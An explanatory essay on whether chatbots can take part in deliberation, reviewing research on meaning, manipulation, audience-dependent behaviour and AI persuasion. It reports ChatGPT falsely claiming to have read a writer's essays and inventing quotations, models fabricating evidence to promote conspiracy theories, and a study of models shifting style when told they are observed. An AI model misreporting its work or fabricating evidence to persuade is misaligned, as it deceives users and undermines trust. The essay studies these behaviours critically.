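1. Deliberation requires speakers who make validity claims, vouching that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere.
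2. These claims rest on the speaker's relations to a shared world, to other people and to the speaker's own mind.
3. Language models lack these relations.
4. So a language model cannot take part in deliberation.
5. So exchanges with a language model can only be instrumental.

The first four steps are about what a language model is. If they are right, no system prompt or interface could make a chatbot a participant in deliberation. The fifth step is about every conversation with a chatbot, including one in which a voter asks for the best objection to the school tax. The two main versions of the argument disagree about whether the fifth step follows from the first four.

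### Speech without a speaker

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that language. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the know-how to produce and understand utterances directed at others. Monti argues that chatbots perform communication impressively but lack full communicative competence.

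The reason is that Habermas ties each validity claim to a relation the speaker has. Suppose a mother at the school-tax meeting says that the town's children need a reading specialist. She has watched her son struggle to read. She will pay the tax, like everyone she is addressing, and her neighbours can see whether her conduct matches the concern she expresses. On Monti's account, a chatbot that produces the same sentence has no comparable relations.

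| Claim | What it rests on in a human speaker | What a chatbot has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Experience of the world | Statistical links to claims in its training text |
| Appropriateness | Relations with others as peers in a shared society | No such relations |
| Sincerity | Inner states that conduct can bear out | Words about feelings, produced by humanlike design |

Monti concludes that any communicative competence a model has is "structurally derivative", because it depends on claims people made in the training text.

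Monti then gives two reasons why a chatbot is not a communicative agent. First, it does not share a lifeworld, Habermas's word for the background of experience, language and practice that people have in common. People become responsible speakers by growing up in one, among others who ask them for reasons. Second, a chatbot cannot reconsider its own rules when it hears a good argument, as a communicative agent can. It may correct a mistake or change its style when a user objects, but it cannot revise the guidelines its developer imposed. If the developer bans certain words, Monti writes, the chatbot can neither use them nor contest the ban. Monti calls systems like this "linguistic machines" because they perform communication without being communicative agents.

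The example of the banned words is more convincing as a point about responsibility than about flexibility. A town clerk whose employer forbids any comment on the ballot cannot lift the ban either, and a chatbot can readily argue against a rule if asked. But the clerk can break the rule or resign, and has to answer for the choice.

### Crowding out and distortion

Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, take the argument all the way to the fifth step. They argue that interactions with generative AI "can only be instrumental" because ChatGPT does not understand a conversation and only produces probable sentences. They also consider it biased and inconsistent over time, and so unreliable "and therefore not sincere". They add that nobody can identify where its biases come from, because the system is unaware of the basis of its own judgements.

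Some of this argument is hasty. A neighbour with a poor memory may sincerely give a different figure for the school budget every week. Researchers can also find a bias without the system being aware of it, by asking the same question about two parties with only the names swapped and comparing the answers. Monti's account of sincerity is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

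Martineau and colleagues worry mainly about society. Habermas described markets and bureaucracies as colonising the lifeworld when they take over activities that depend on mutual understanding. Martineau and colleagues think chatbots are now colonising conversation. Chatbots crowd it out as people use them for more and more activities at work, in private and in public, and distort it by giving the illusion of communicative action. In their example, a romantic relationship with a chatbot tailored to one's preferences is much easier than one with a person, so people may lose the habit of relationships with other people. They conclude that society should limit these tools to "clearly delimited instrumental uses".

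The claim that chatbots crowd out public deliberation is about how people spend their time, so an analysis of how chatbots work cannot establish it. A town could test the claim by offering a chatbot to a random half of its households and counting how many people from each half attended a meeting on school taxes. The chatbot could lower or raise attendance, because a voter who has rehearsed the objections in private might stay at home or might feel confident enough to speak in public for the first time.

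Some evidence suggests that chatbots imitate the signs of a human relationship. In Dönmez and Falenska's comparison of arguments from an online forum, about 23 percent of human comments contained none of the nine social signals that classifiers were used to detect, and only about 2 percent contained four. Every model-written argument contained at least one signal, and some had six. The charge of illusion requires that readers take phrases such as "I understand your perspective" to mean that somebody has understood them, but the study did not test this.

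The proposed limit is also hard to apply. Asking a chatbot what the tax would cost a household is clearly an instrumental use. Asking it for the opponents' best objection is instrumental too, since the voter is using a tool to get something, yet hearing objections is a central part of deliberation. A rule that allowed only the first request would need some other justification.

### Meaning without a mind

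In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the more radical view that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning at all. They argue that what a sentence means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it because she mistakes a cricket bat for the animal, while everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret the words differently. The argument then extends to pronouns, to words such as "tall" that depend on a comparison, and finally to all language,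 since any string of sounds or letters could have belonged to a different language with different meanings.

The same problem could arise with the school tax. "The tax will rise by 10 percent" might mean that the bill will rise by a tenth, or that the rate will rise from 2 percent to 12. A voter can ask the speaker at the meeting which one she meant. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there would be no fact about which one the chatbot meant, although the voter could still look up the ballot text.

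Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that meaning is "a low bar". They think that much of human language use also relies on social conventions and largely mechanical processing, so a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without a mind behind it. They add that calling a chatbot's output meaningful does not endorse it, and that critics need to treat the output as meaningful to explain what goes wrong.

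Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would read them as an editor would, then praised a piece it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. People can call that answer false only if they accept that it means something.

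Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument about whether a chatbot's statements can be criticized, because it would be strange if nobody could accuse a chatbot of getting the school budget wrong. But they deliberately leave aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. A validity claim also needs someone to vouch for the sentence, and their theory doesn't show that anyone does.

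The dispute matters less for the voter than it appears. Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard a language model's outputs as meaningless, but they accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. So even on the most sceptical view, a voter could use a chatbot to learn what a reading specialist does.

### Sources and explanations

Many chatbots can search for documents while composing an answer and link to the ones they use, a technique called retrieval. If a chatbot links to the line in the school's accounts that would fund the specialist, the voter can read it. The claim then rests on the treasurer's figures, and it no longer matters that the model has never visited the school. The mother at the meeting has probably not audited the accounts either. Like the chatbot, she is passing on other people's claims, and the voter can check them against the same document.

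This is a good objection to the idea that models cannot contribute truth claims worth discussing, but it is much weaker for the other two kinds of claim. A document can report what supporters and opponents value, but it can't settle whether a specialist is worth the money. Nor can readers tell from a link to the accounts whether the operator chose the chatbot's sources to favour one side.

Monti accepts part of the objection. A chatbot that could explain its answers would treat the user as someone who is owed reasons, which would bring the exchange closer to one between people. But Monti wants more than text that looks like an explanation. The system might, for example, show which of its training sources were most relevant to a statement, and how. This is more demanding than requiring a link to a supporting document, which a chatbot could find after producing its answer.

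Guinzburg's conversation illustrates why the difference matters. After she caught the invented quotations, ChatGPT said that it could usually read articles on Medium but that Substack had blocked it. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not read the Medium articles either. Its explanation sounded like a confession but was as unreliable as the quotations. Pütz, who studies how chatbots recover from misunderstandings, similarly argues that they do so by using feedback from their human partners, without understanding what is going on.

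In Monti's view, a chatbot would not be a communicative agent even if it explained itself perfectly. People can fail to explain themselves, but they have experience to draw on when they try, and a model has none. The exchange also remains one-sided, because a chatbot can convince a voter, but if it says that the voter has convinced it, Monti denies that it holds any conviction.

Monti's reply refutes the claim that sources would make chatbots full participants, but few people ask for sources for that reason. They want to know whether the school can afford the post, and for that a link to the accounts is better than a sincere neighbour's memory.

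### How far the "stochastic parrot" premise survives

Martineau and colleagues call ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. According to Perez Leon's *Do Language Models Communicate?* (2024), that paper disputed the claim that language models can communicate or understand. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and the phrase describes a system that strings together likely words without grasping what they are about.

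This is still partly right as a description of how models produce text, but it is out of date as a limit on what they can do. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a result, found with the AI model Fable, that disproved a long-standing conjecture in algebra in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. Repeating likely phrases doesn't explain a result like that. The example also shows how a contribution can survive scrutiny without anyone trusting its source, since any mathematician can check it.

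This progress weakens Martineau and colleagues' version of the argument more than Monti's. If chatbots are kept out of deliberation because they only produce plausible sentences, each new ability weakens the case for excluding them. But a system does not gain neighbours, a tax bill or a reputation to lose by disproving a conjecture. In *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) anticipated that models might soon interact more directly with the world, but doubted that this would amount to the relations people have with their lifeworld. However, some of Monti's evidence is dated. The claim that models cannot reason about other people's mental states rests on a 2023 study, which predates all the models in the comparison with deliberative polls.

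Other philosophers think that Habermas's theory could admit machines. In the special journal issue *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs*, Crosato (2024) introduces an essay in which Paolo Capriati considers two obstacles, that machines may not be able to understand and that they may not be able to have interests. Interests matter because Habermas held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in rational discussion.

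Capriati uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to discuss whether machines can understand. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by following a computer's instructions. People outside would wrongly think that someone in the room understood Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland, among others, reply by imagining a machine that reproduces the sequence of nerve activity in a Chinese speaker's brain. If that machine processes information just as the speaker's brain does, it is hard to see why it wouldn't understand. Capriati concludes that anyone who wants to exclude machines has to prove that they cannot understand. Capriati also argues that goals can take the place of interests, and a machine can pursue goals.

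The argument supports its modest conclusion about understanding, but nothing stronger. It shows that some possible machine might understand, not that a language model does, and language models don't reproduce the activity of a human brain nerve by nerve. Replacing interests with goals is less convincing. A thermostat has a goal, its set temperature, but nobody needs its consent to a heating policy. A chatbot also wouldn't pay the school tax. That might be a reason to deny it a vote on the matter, but not to exclude its arguments, just as an expert on reading who lives in another town could still answer questions at the meeting.

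Capriati and Monti also disagree about explanation. Capriati considers a machine a candidate for discussion only if people cannot fully predict or explain its behaviour, because a fully predictable machine is just a tool and there is nothing to reach an understanding about. Monti thinks a chatbot comes closer to taking part if it can explain itself. Unpredictability alone seems a poor qualification, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. People want a partner in deliberation to respond to reasons, and neither opacity nor a list of training sources guarantees that.

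### Helping without taking part

Even if Monti is right that no language model can be a participant, the voter may still deliberate better with one. Deliberative polls give people briefing materials, which are not participants either, because discussion goes better with them. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group might agree on, could likewise help a group without being one of its members.

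The first premise of the argument is therefore true of some kinds of deliberation and false of others. A voter can weigh reasons alone. Habermas set a stricter requirement for norms that bind everyone. As Monti's 2026 paper explains, he held that justifying such norms takes a real discussion among the people involved, because one person working through all the arguments privately cannot know that the others are convinced. A chatbot can help the voter prepare for that discussion but cannot replace the neighbours in it. If every household consulted a chatbot and nobody went to the meeting, each vote might be well informed, but the town would not have deliberated together.

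In an earlier paper, Monti argued that a language model, though a tool, makes a contribution that is "not merely instrumental", because it writes original passages that can clarify a difficult idea, summarise several views or introduce one that everyone had overlooked. It could especially help people who are at a disadvantage in public debate because of a disability or a lack of rhetorical training. So Monti accepts that models are not communicative agents but rejects the conclusion that Martineau and colleagues draw from this.

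Monti uses Habermas's remarks on animals to explain how something can join in without being responsible. People interact with a dog in ways that create obligations only for the people. Monti proposes that whoever brings a language model's text into a discussion should disclose where it came from and be ready to answer when others challenge its claims. Responsibility for the text may also extend to the developer, the company's owners and the people who share it, depending on who played a decisive part.

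At the school-tax meeting, a resident could read out a chatbot's estimate of the cost, say that a chatbot produced it, and take questions. If the estimate proved wrong, the resident would have to withdraw it. This supplies much of what the model lacks, because a person with a stake in the town now vouches for the claim. It is harder to arrange when a voter consults the chatbot alone, because nobody else is present to answer for its output and the operator may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms of use.

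### From "not an agent" to "manipulative"

Critics sometimes go from saying that a chatbot isn't a communicative agent to saying that it manipulates people. This step is easy to make because the word "instrumental" has two senses. The Tufts University teaching page on Habermas explains instrumental action as making another person your instrument. But people also act instrumentally when they use a thing to get something done. A voter who asks a chatbot to calculate a tax bill does this without being manipulated.

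Stated in full, the inference needs an additional premise:

1. A language model is not a communicative agent.
2. Any influence on people that doesn't come from a communicative agent is manipulative.
3. So any influence that a language model has on people is manipulative.

The second premise is false. A railway departure board influences hundreds of people an hour. It has no lifeworld and cannot discuss its reasons, but it manipulates nobody as long as the railway keeps it accurate. The premise also misuses Habermas's theory, in which communicative and strategic action both require an actor. If a model isn't an actor, it can do neither, and any argument that it cannot sincerely seek understanding also implies that it cannot pretend to seek it.

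A narrower premise might be enough, such as that somebody else is acting strategically through the model. This is clearly true when the Yes campaign disguises its chatbot as a neutral guide, but it depends on the campaign's aim and the label on its website, and it would be false of the same model in an honest guide. Monti (2026) lends some support to this point, observing that the values models express are erratic, depend heavily on context and can be controlled by developers and expert users, though Monti also worries that this control could become a form of domination. If outsiders can steer a model towards very different values, its lack of agency cannot by itself determine how it affects the voter.

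Another candidate comes from Martineau and colleagues' charge of distortion. If a chatbot's manner leads people to believe that someone understands them, and they accept its claims partly for that reason, it could be influencing them by deception whatever the operator intended, even when every claim is accurate. This would apply to ChatGPT's promise to read Guinzburg's essays, which gave her a false reason to trust its advice.

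Whether the argument applies generally is an empirical question. Dönmez and Falenska describe a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people often found pro-vaccination messages written by AI more persuasive than human ones, unless they were labelled as AI-generated. This suggests that beliefs about who is speaking can affect persuasion, though it doesn't show that unlabelled readers imagined an understanding author. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. An operator can state clearly that the user is talking to a machine and remove phrases that claim understanding or personal concern. If the influence remains after those changes, the illusion of an understanding author was not responsible for it.

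### A model's register before an audience

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Vinicius Covas and Jorge Alberto Hidalgo Toledo connect language models with strategic action in a different way, by looking only at behaviour. They call a model's behaviour "functional strategic action" if the model adapts its communication to the expected audience in the way a strategic speaker would.

In April 2026 the researchers ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded. In each debate, four copies exchanged 40 messages over ten rounds on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The debates differed only in the system prompt. In one group of 20, the researchers used it to tell the copies that university researchers were observing, recording and evaluating the session. In the other four groups, they changed the description of who was watching or said that nobody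 was.

The researchers measured variety of vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The tax pays for the teacher" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The main result was how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last. They also measured message length.

| Audience described in the system prompt | Average rise in vocabulary ratio | Average message length, in characters |
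|---|---|---|
| University researchers, observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers, also evaluating | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor, with no humans observing | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody, in a closed session | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers as readers, without monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

In an overall test, the groups differed in vocabulary by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031). When the researchers compared the groups in pairs and corrected for multiple tests, only one difference remained significant. Vocabulary rose about one standard deviation more when university researchers were observing than when they were only the intended readers (p = 0.034). The difference between sessions that the prompt described as watched and as unwatched, which is the comparison the title brings to mind, was not significant. Neither was the difference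 between human observers and the AI auditor, so the researchers' suggestion that human evaluation has a stronger effect remains a guess.

The result for length was much clearer (p < 0.001). Messages for an audience of researchers were longer than those in every other group, but only by 31 to 41 characters, or about one short phrase. Emotional tone did not differ significantly.

The researchers also read the messages and found the same philosophical positions at a similar level of sophistication in every group. The groups differed in register, the style a speaker adopts for an occasion. When researchers observed them, the models often numbered their points and used bold headings, whereas in the closed sessions they wrote more flowing prose.

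Even the findings about register call for caution. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so a change in message length between the first and last rounds could alter the vocabulary ratio by itself. The subject may also have mattered, since a prompt about evaluating the models' "representation of their own nature" could have an unusual effect on a debate about AI consciousness. The researchers report rerunning four of the conditions with almost identical results, and in three of them the averages agree to the first decimal place. With 20 debates in each group and the reported spread, chance alone would usually separate two such averages by one or two percentage points. The second run therefore can't count as independent confirmation until this close agreement is explained.

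Above all, a change of register is weak evidence of strategic action, since the study had no human audience and measured neither persuasion nor argument quality. Adapting one's style to listeners is also part of speaking appropriately, which Habermas counts among the ordinary commitments of communicative action. The mother at the school-tax meeting probably speaks more formally there than at home, and nobody would call that manipulation. To establish that a model was acting strategically, researchers would have to show that it kept pushing towards one outcome while changing its methods to suit the audience.

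The experiment shows that a sentence or two in the system prompt can change how the same model writes. The researchers attribute such patterns to the choices of the people who train, configure and deploy the model, and deny that the patterns reveal "a 'will' in the machine".

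## The argument that purpose and instructions decide

If a sentence or two in a system prompt can change how a model writes, a longer prompt might change whether it informs readers or misleads them. This suggests an argument directly opposed to the view that a model's construction settles the matter:

1. The same model informs people under one set of instructions and misleads them under another.
2. Whatever varies while the model stays fixed cannot be due to the model.
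3. So deployment decides whether a chatbot informs or misleads.

The argument is appealing because the Yes campaign and an honest voter guide could rent the same model from the same company, and the voter would get advocacy from one and an explanation from the other. Searching the network for the cause of that difference would seem pointless. Premise 1 is a factual claim that researchers have tested on thousands of people. Premise 2 is a general principle about causes, and it is the weaker of the two.

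### Norms that depend on the conversation

A related philosophical argument concerns the standards for a good conversation rather than its causes. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that nobody can judge how well a chatbot speaks without knowing what the conversation is for.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as a cooperative activity in which each contribution should suit the "accepted purpose or direction" of the exchange. Under his four maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and not much more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point, and be clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider these sensible defaults for chatbots, but think the maxims give little guidance until someone specifies the purpose. For example, forty claims about the school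 tax might be right for the town's auditor but too many for a voter with ten minutes.

The argument's main examples are three kinds of conversation. In science the aim is knowledge, so accuracy, evidence and consistency come first, although a journal article must meet stricter standards than a textbook or a chat about hunches. In democratic discussion the aim is to let people who disagree cooperate, which calls for civility, honesty about one's own views and a willingness to justify them. In storytelling the aim is something original, and truth hardly matters. A chatbot could write the false sentence "The mayor spent the reading budget on a statue" in a short story without misleading anybody, but in a voter guide it would be a serious falsehood.

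The standard also depends on the kind of sentence. "It's raining" is good if it is true, advice is good if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue, and a promise is good if the speaker keeps it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of chatbots that express feelings they may not have or make promises they may be unable to keep. But they allow that a therapy chatbot might say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the service is open about what it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask which sentences a chatbot should produce in a given role, whereas Monti asked whether it can vouch for a sentence at all.

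If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right, whether a model is a good partner in conversation depends on the occasion. This tells us which standards apply, but not what makes a model meet them. Similarly, the standard for a good knife depends on whether it is for slicing bread or for surgery, but whether a knife meets that standard depends on how it was made. Much of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice is for developers. For example, they want a more varied group of people to label training data, and suggest that reinforcement learning could make models more sensitive to context. There would be little need for these changes if a good system prompt were enough.

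Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view also doesn't let an operator justify whatever behaviour it likes by citing a purpose, because Grice's principle refers to the purpose that the participants accept. The parent who opened the homework chatbot accepted a conversation about reading exercises, so the operator's private wish for a yes vote doesn't change the norms of that conversation. They also think that every account of democratic discussion rules out insults, threats and deliberate subversion of public debate, though they acknowledge that real conversations often mix the three kinds they distinguish, as political satire does.

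### One model arguing both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of premise 1. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so their belief could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed either to debunk the theory or to promote it, which they call "bunking". Fact-checking software rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2 percent true.

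The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse requests. The system prompt told it to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief rose by 13.6 points among people who talked to the promoter and fell by 12.1 among those who talked to the debunker. The two effects did not differ significantly in size (p = 0.23).

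The experiment had no control group, because in earlier experiments of this kind people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. The omission does little harm, since drift might shift everyone's beliefs by a few points but can't explain a gap of about 26 points between two randomly assigned groups.

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues used the standard GPT-4o to test whether the results depended on FAR.AI having removed the safeguards, and the results were nearly the same. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief rose by 11.9 points. When instructed to debunk the theory, it lowered belief by 12.9 points. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

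The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common with the debunker. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who talked to the debunker moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who talked to the promoter. The promoter persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunker got a smaller number to abandon it.

People did not seem to penalise the model for misleading them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. Participants also rated the promoter as more informative, more collaborative and no more biased, and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunker seemed less collaborative because it had to challenge a theory that participants half believed. These ratings are less secure than the results for belief.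 Both the ratings and trust favour the debunker in a later analysis in the same paper, which pools all four experiments but includes only conversations in which the model did as instructed. The paper's abstract and discussion mention only the results that favour the promoter.

Corrections worked well. The researchers told everyone in the promotion group that the chatbot had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 percent ended at 10. The order of the conversations does not fully explain this, because people in the fourth experiment's debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted after it. But the corrections came within minutes, from a system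 with access to the whole conversation, and an operator who set out to mislead voters would be unlikely to provide them.

So one part of premise 1 is true for GPT-4o. The same parameters moved people towards a false belief under one instruction and away from it under another. Whether the model "informed" anyone is less clear. The debunking prompt reversed the goal of the promotion prompt but still allowed the model to invent evidence, and nothing a participant wrote could change the debunking goal. In Habermas's terms, both uses of the model were strategic. The comparison with deliberative polls is better evidence that a model can help people weigh an issue, because no model in it was instructed to persuade.

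### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing invented evidence and told the standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The table shows average changes in belief and the share of the model's checkable claims for its assigned side that the fact-checking software rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
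|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed nearly two-thirds of the promoter's effect and made no significant difference to the debunker's. Part of the reduction came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the promoter did not really argue for the theory, and often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the promoter did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of its previous effect.

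The second and third experiments used separate samples, so random assignment does not guarantee that their participants were alike. Those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. Debunking had a similar effect in both experiments, which is some evidence that the samples responded similarly, but a single experiment that randomly assigned people to a prompt with or without the sentence about accuracy would provide stronger evidence.

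The effect that remained suggests that banning falsehoods would not be enough to prevent manipulation. A promoter limited to accurate claims can still select suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side so that they imply something false. The researchers call this paltering. The supposedly neutral voter guide is an example, because it omits the school's spare money. Paltering was also common when the model was free to lie. In the second experiment, the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

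The result fits the argument for deployment, since one change to the system prompt greatly reduced the harm. But the instruction could work only because GPT-4o could tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow it. A model whose training text was full of the theory might have treated the theory as true and, while following the same instruction, promoted it as confidently as before.

### The same instructions given to four models

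An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered only these three experiments, all with GPT-4o. On their own, they suggest that instructions decide whether a model supports deliberation or manipulation. For the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all since superseded. The models had their developers' usual safeguards, and the prompts again allowed them to invent evidence.

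| Model told to promote the theory | How often it tried | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini behaved much as GPT-4o had, and when told to debunk they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and declined in another 15.6 percent, so people came away believing it less. Premise 1 is therefore false for this model, at least with these prompts.

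GPT-5.2's post-training may explain its behaviour, but the experiment can't confirm this because the four models differ in every layer at once. Costello and colleagues describe that behaviour as evidence that the right safeguards can favour accurate beliefs. They add that such safeguards need deliberate design, since the other three companies' models lacked them. The experiment does count against blaming next-word prediction in general for a chatbot's willingness to mislead, since companies train all such models to predict text and one of these four mostly wouldn't mislead.

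Private beliefs were also easier to change than what people would say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the largest rise in supportive posts was 8.8 points, with Claude, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they half believe. The measure was hypothetical, though, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

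### What makes a model more persuasive

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and separating the layers requires a study that varies them deliberately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this for several layers in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after. The study covered more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, averaging about nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

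The table shows how much each factor changed the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale. For comparison, the average condition in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points.

| What changed | Layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | Construction | 1.59 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | Post-training | 3.50 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, with Llama models | Post-training | 2.32 |
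| The same, with commercial models | Post-training | 0.63 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations | Post-training | 0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | Deployment | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | Mostly deployment | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report relative gains in persuasiveness of up to 51 percent from post-training and up to 27 percent from prompting. The instruction to use facts, for example, raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, an increase of 27 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that can run on a laptop, went from roughly 6 points to 9 when a second model picked its replies, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

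The researchers conclude that size matters less than post-training and prompting, which is right for someone who already has a leading model and wants a more persuasive one. They estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only about 3.2 points. But the models they tested differed in computation by a factor of more than 10,000. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, the top and bottom of that range differ by over 6 points, more than the effect of any other factor in the table. How a model is built therefore looks unimportant mainly when everyone can use a large one.

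The figures for post-training also need some care. The two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, but OpenAI had not disclosed everything it changed. In the experiments with Llama, where the researchers controlled the procedure, most of the gain came from a method that, unlike reinforcement learning, did not alter the parameters of the model that wrote the replies. At each turn that model wrote at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the person saw only the reply with the highest prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues call this post-training because they had to train the second model, but an operator could add it to a finished chatbot. Under premise 2, its effect would then count as an effect of deployment.

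The researchers compared eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, which means asking about the person's views at length before arguing. Deep canvassing has the most in common with deliberation, but it was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, as was the appeal to moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. An operator who cares only about results therefore has a reason to skip the listening, although the researchers stress that people might do deep canvassing better than these models did.

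The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to explain much of the difference between the more and less persuasive conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims and called the measure information density. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. This does not establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use evidence might also make a model sound more authoritative. The correlation between density and persuasiveness across instructions is also imprecise. It was estimated at 0.77 but could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

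Two models made more claims when told to use facts, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction, and 62 percent were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern. Using the second model to pick replies also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had almost no effect on persuasion.

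The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers explicitly told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. Across the study, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts quickly seems to run short of good ones, though the cause of the false claims matters little to a voter who can check only four out of forty.

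An operator could also combine the methods. The combinations of model, instructions, post-training and personal information that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Conversations using these combinations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across the study. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month later.

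Every chatbot in the study had instructions to persuade. The results therefore show how far an operator can increase a model's influence, and how much less accurate it becomes, but not what would have happened if the operator had asked for a balanced explanation. They also don't support the conclusion that deployment alone determines how persuasive a model is, because instructions and changes to the model both made a substantial difference.

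### Two models under two instructions

Premise 2 is that whatever varies while the model stays fixed cannot be due to the model. An example with invented models and numbers shows what is wrong with this. Suppose researchers test two models on the school tax, each with two system prompts. In one prompt they tell the model to explain both sides, and in the other they tell it to get a yes vote by whatever means work. A panel reads 100 conversations of each kind and counts how many mislead the voter about something important.

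| | Explain both sides | Win a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 65 |
| Model B | 5 | 15 |

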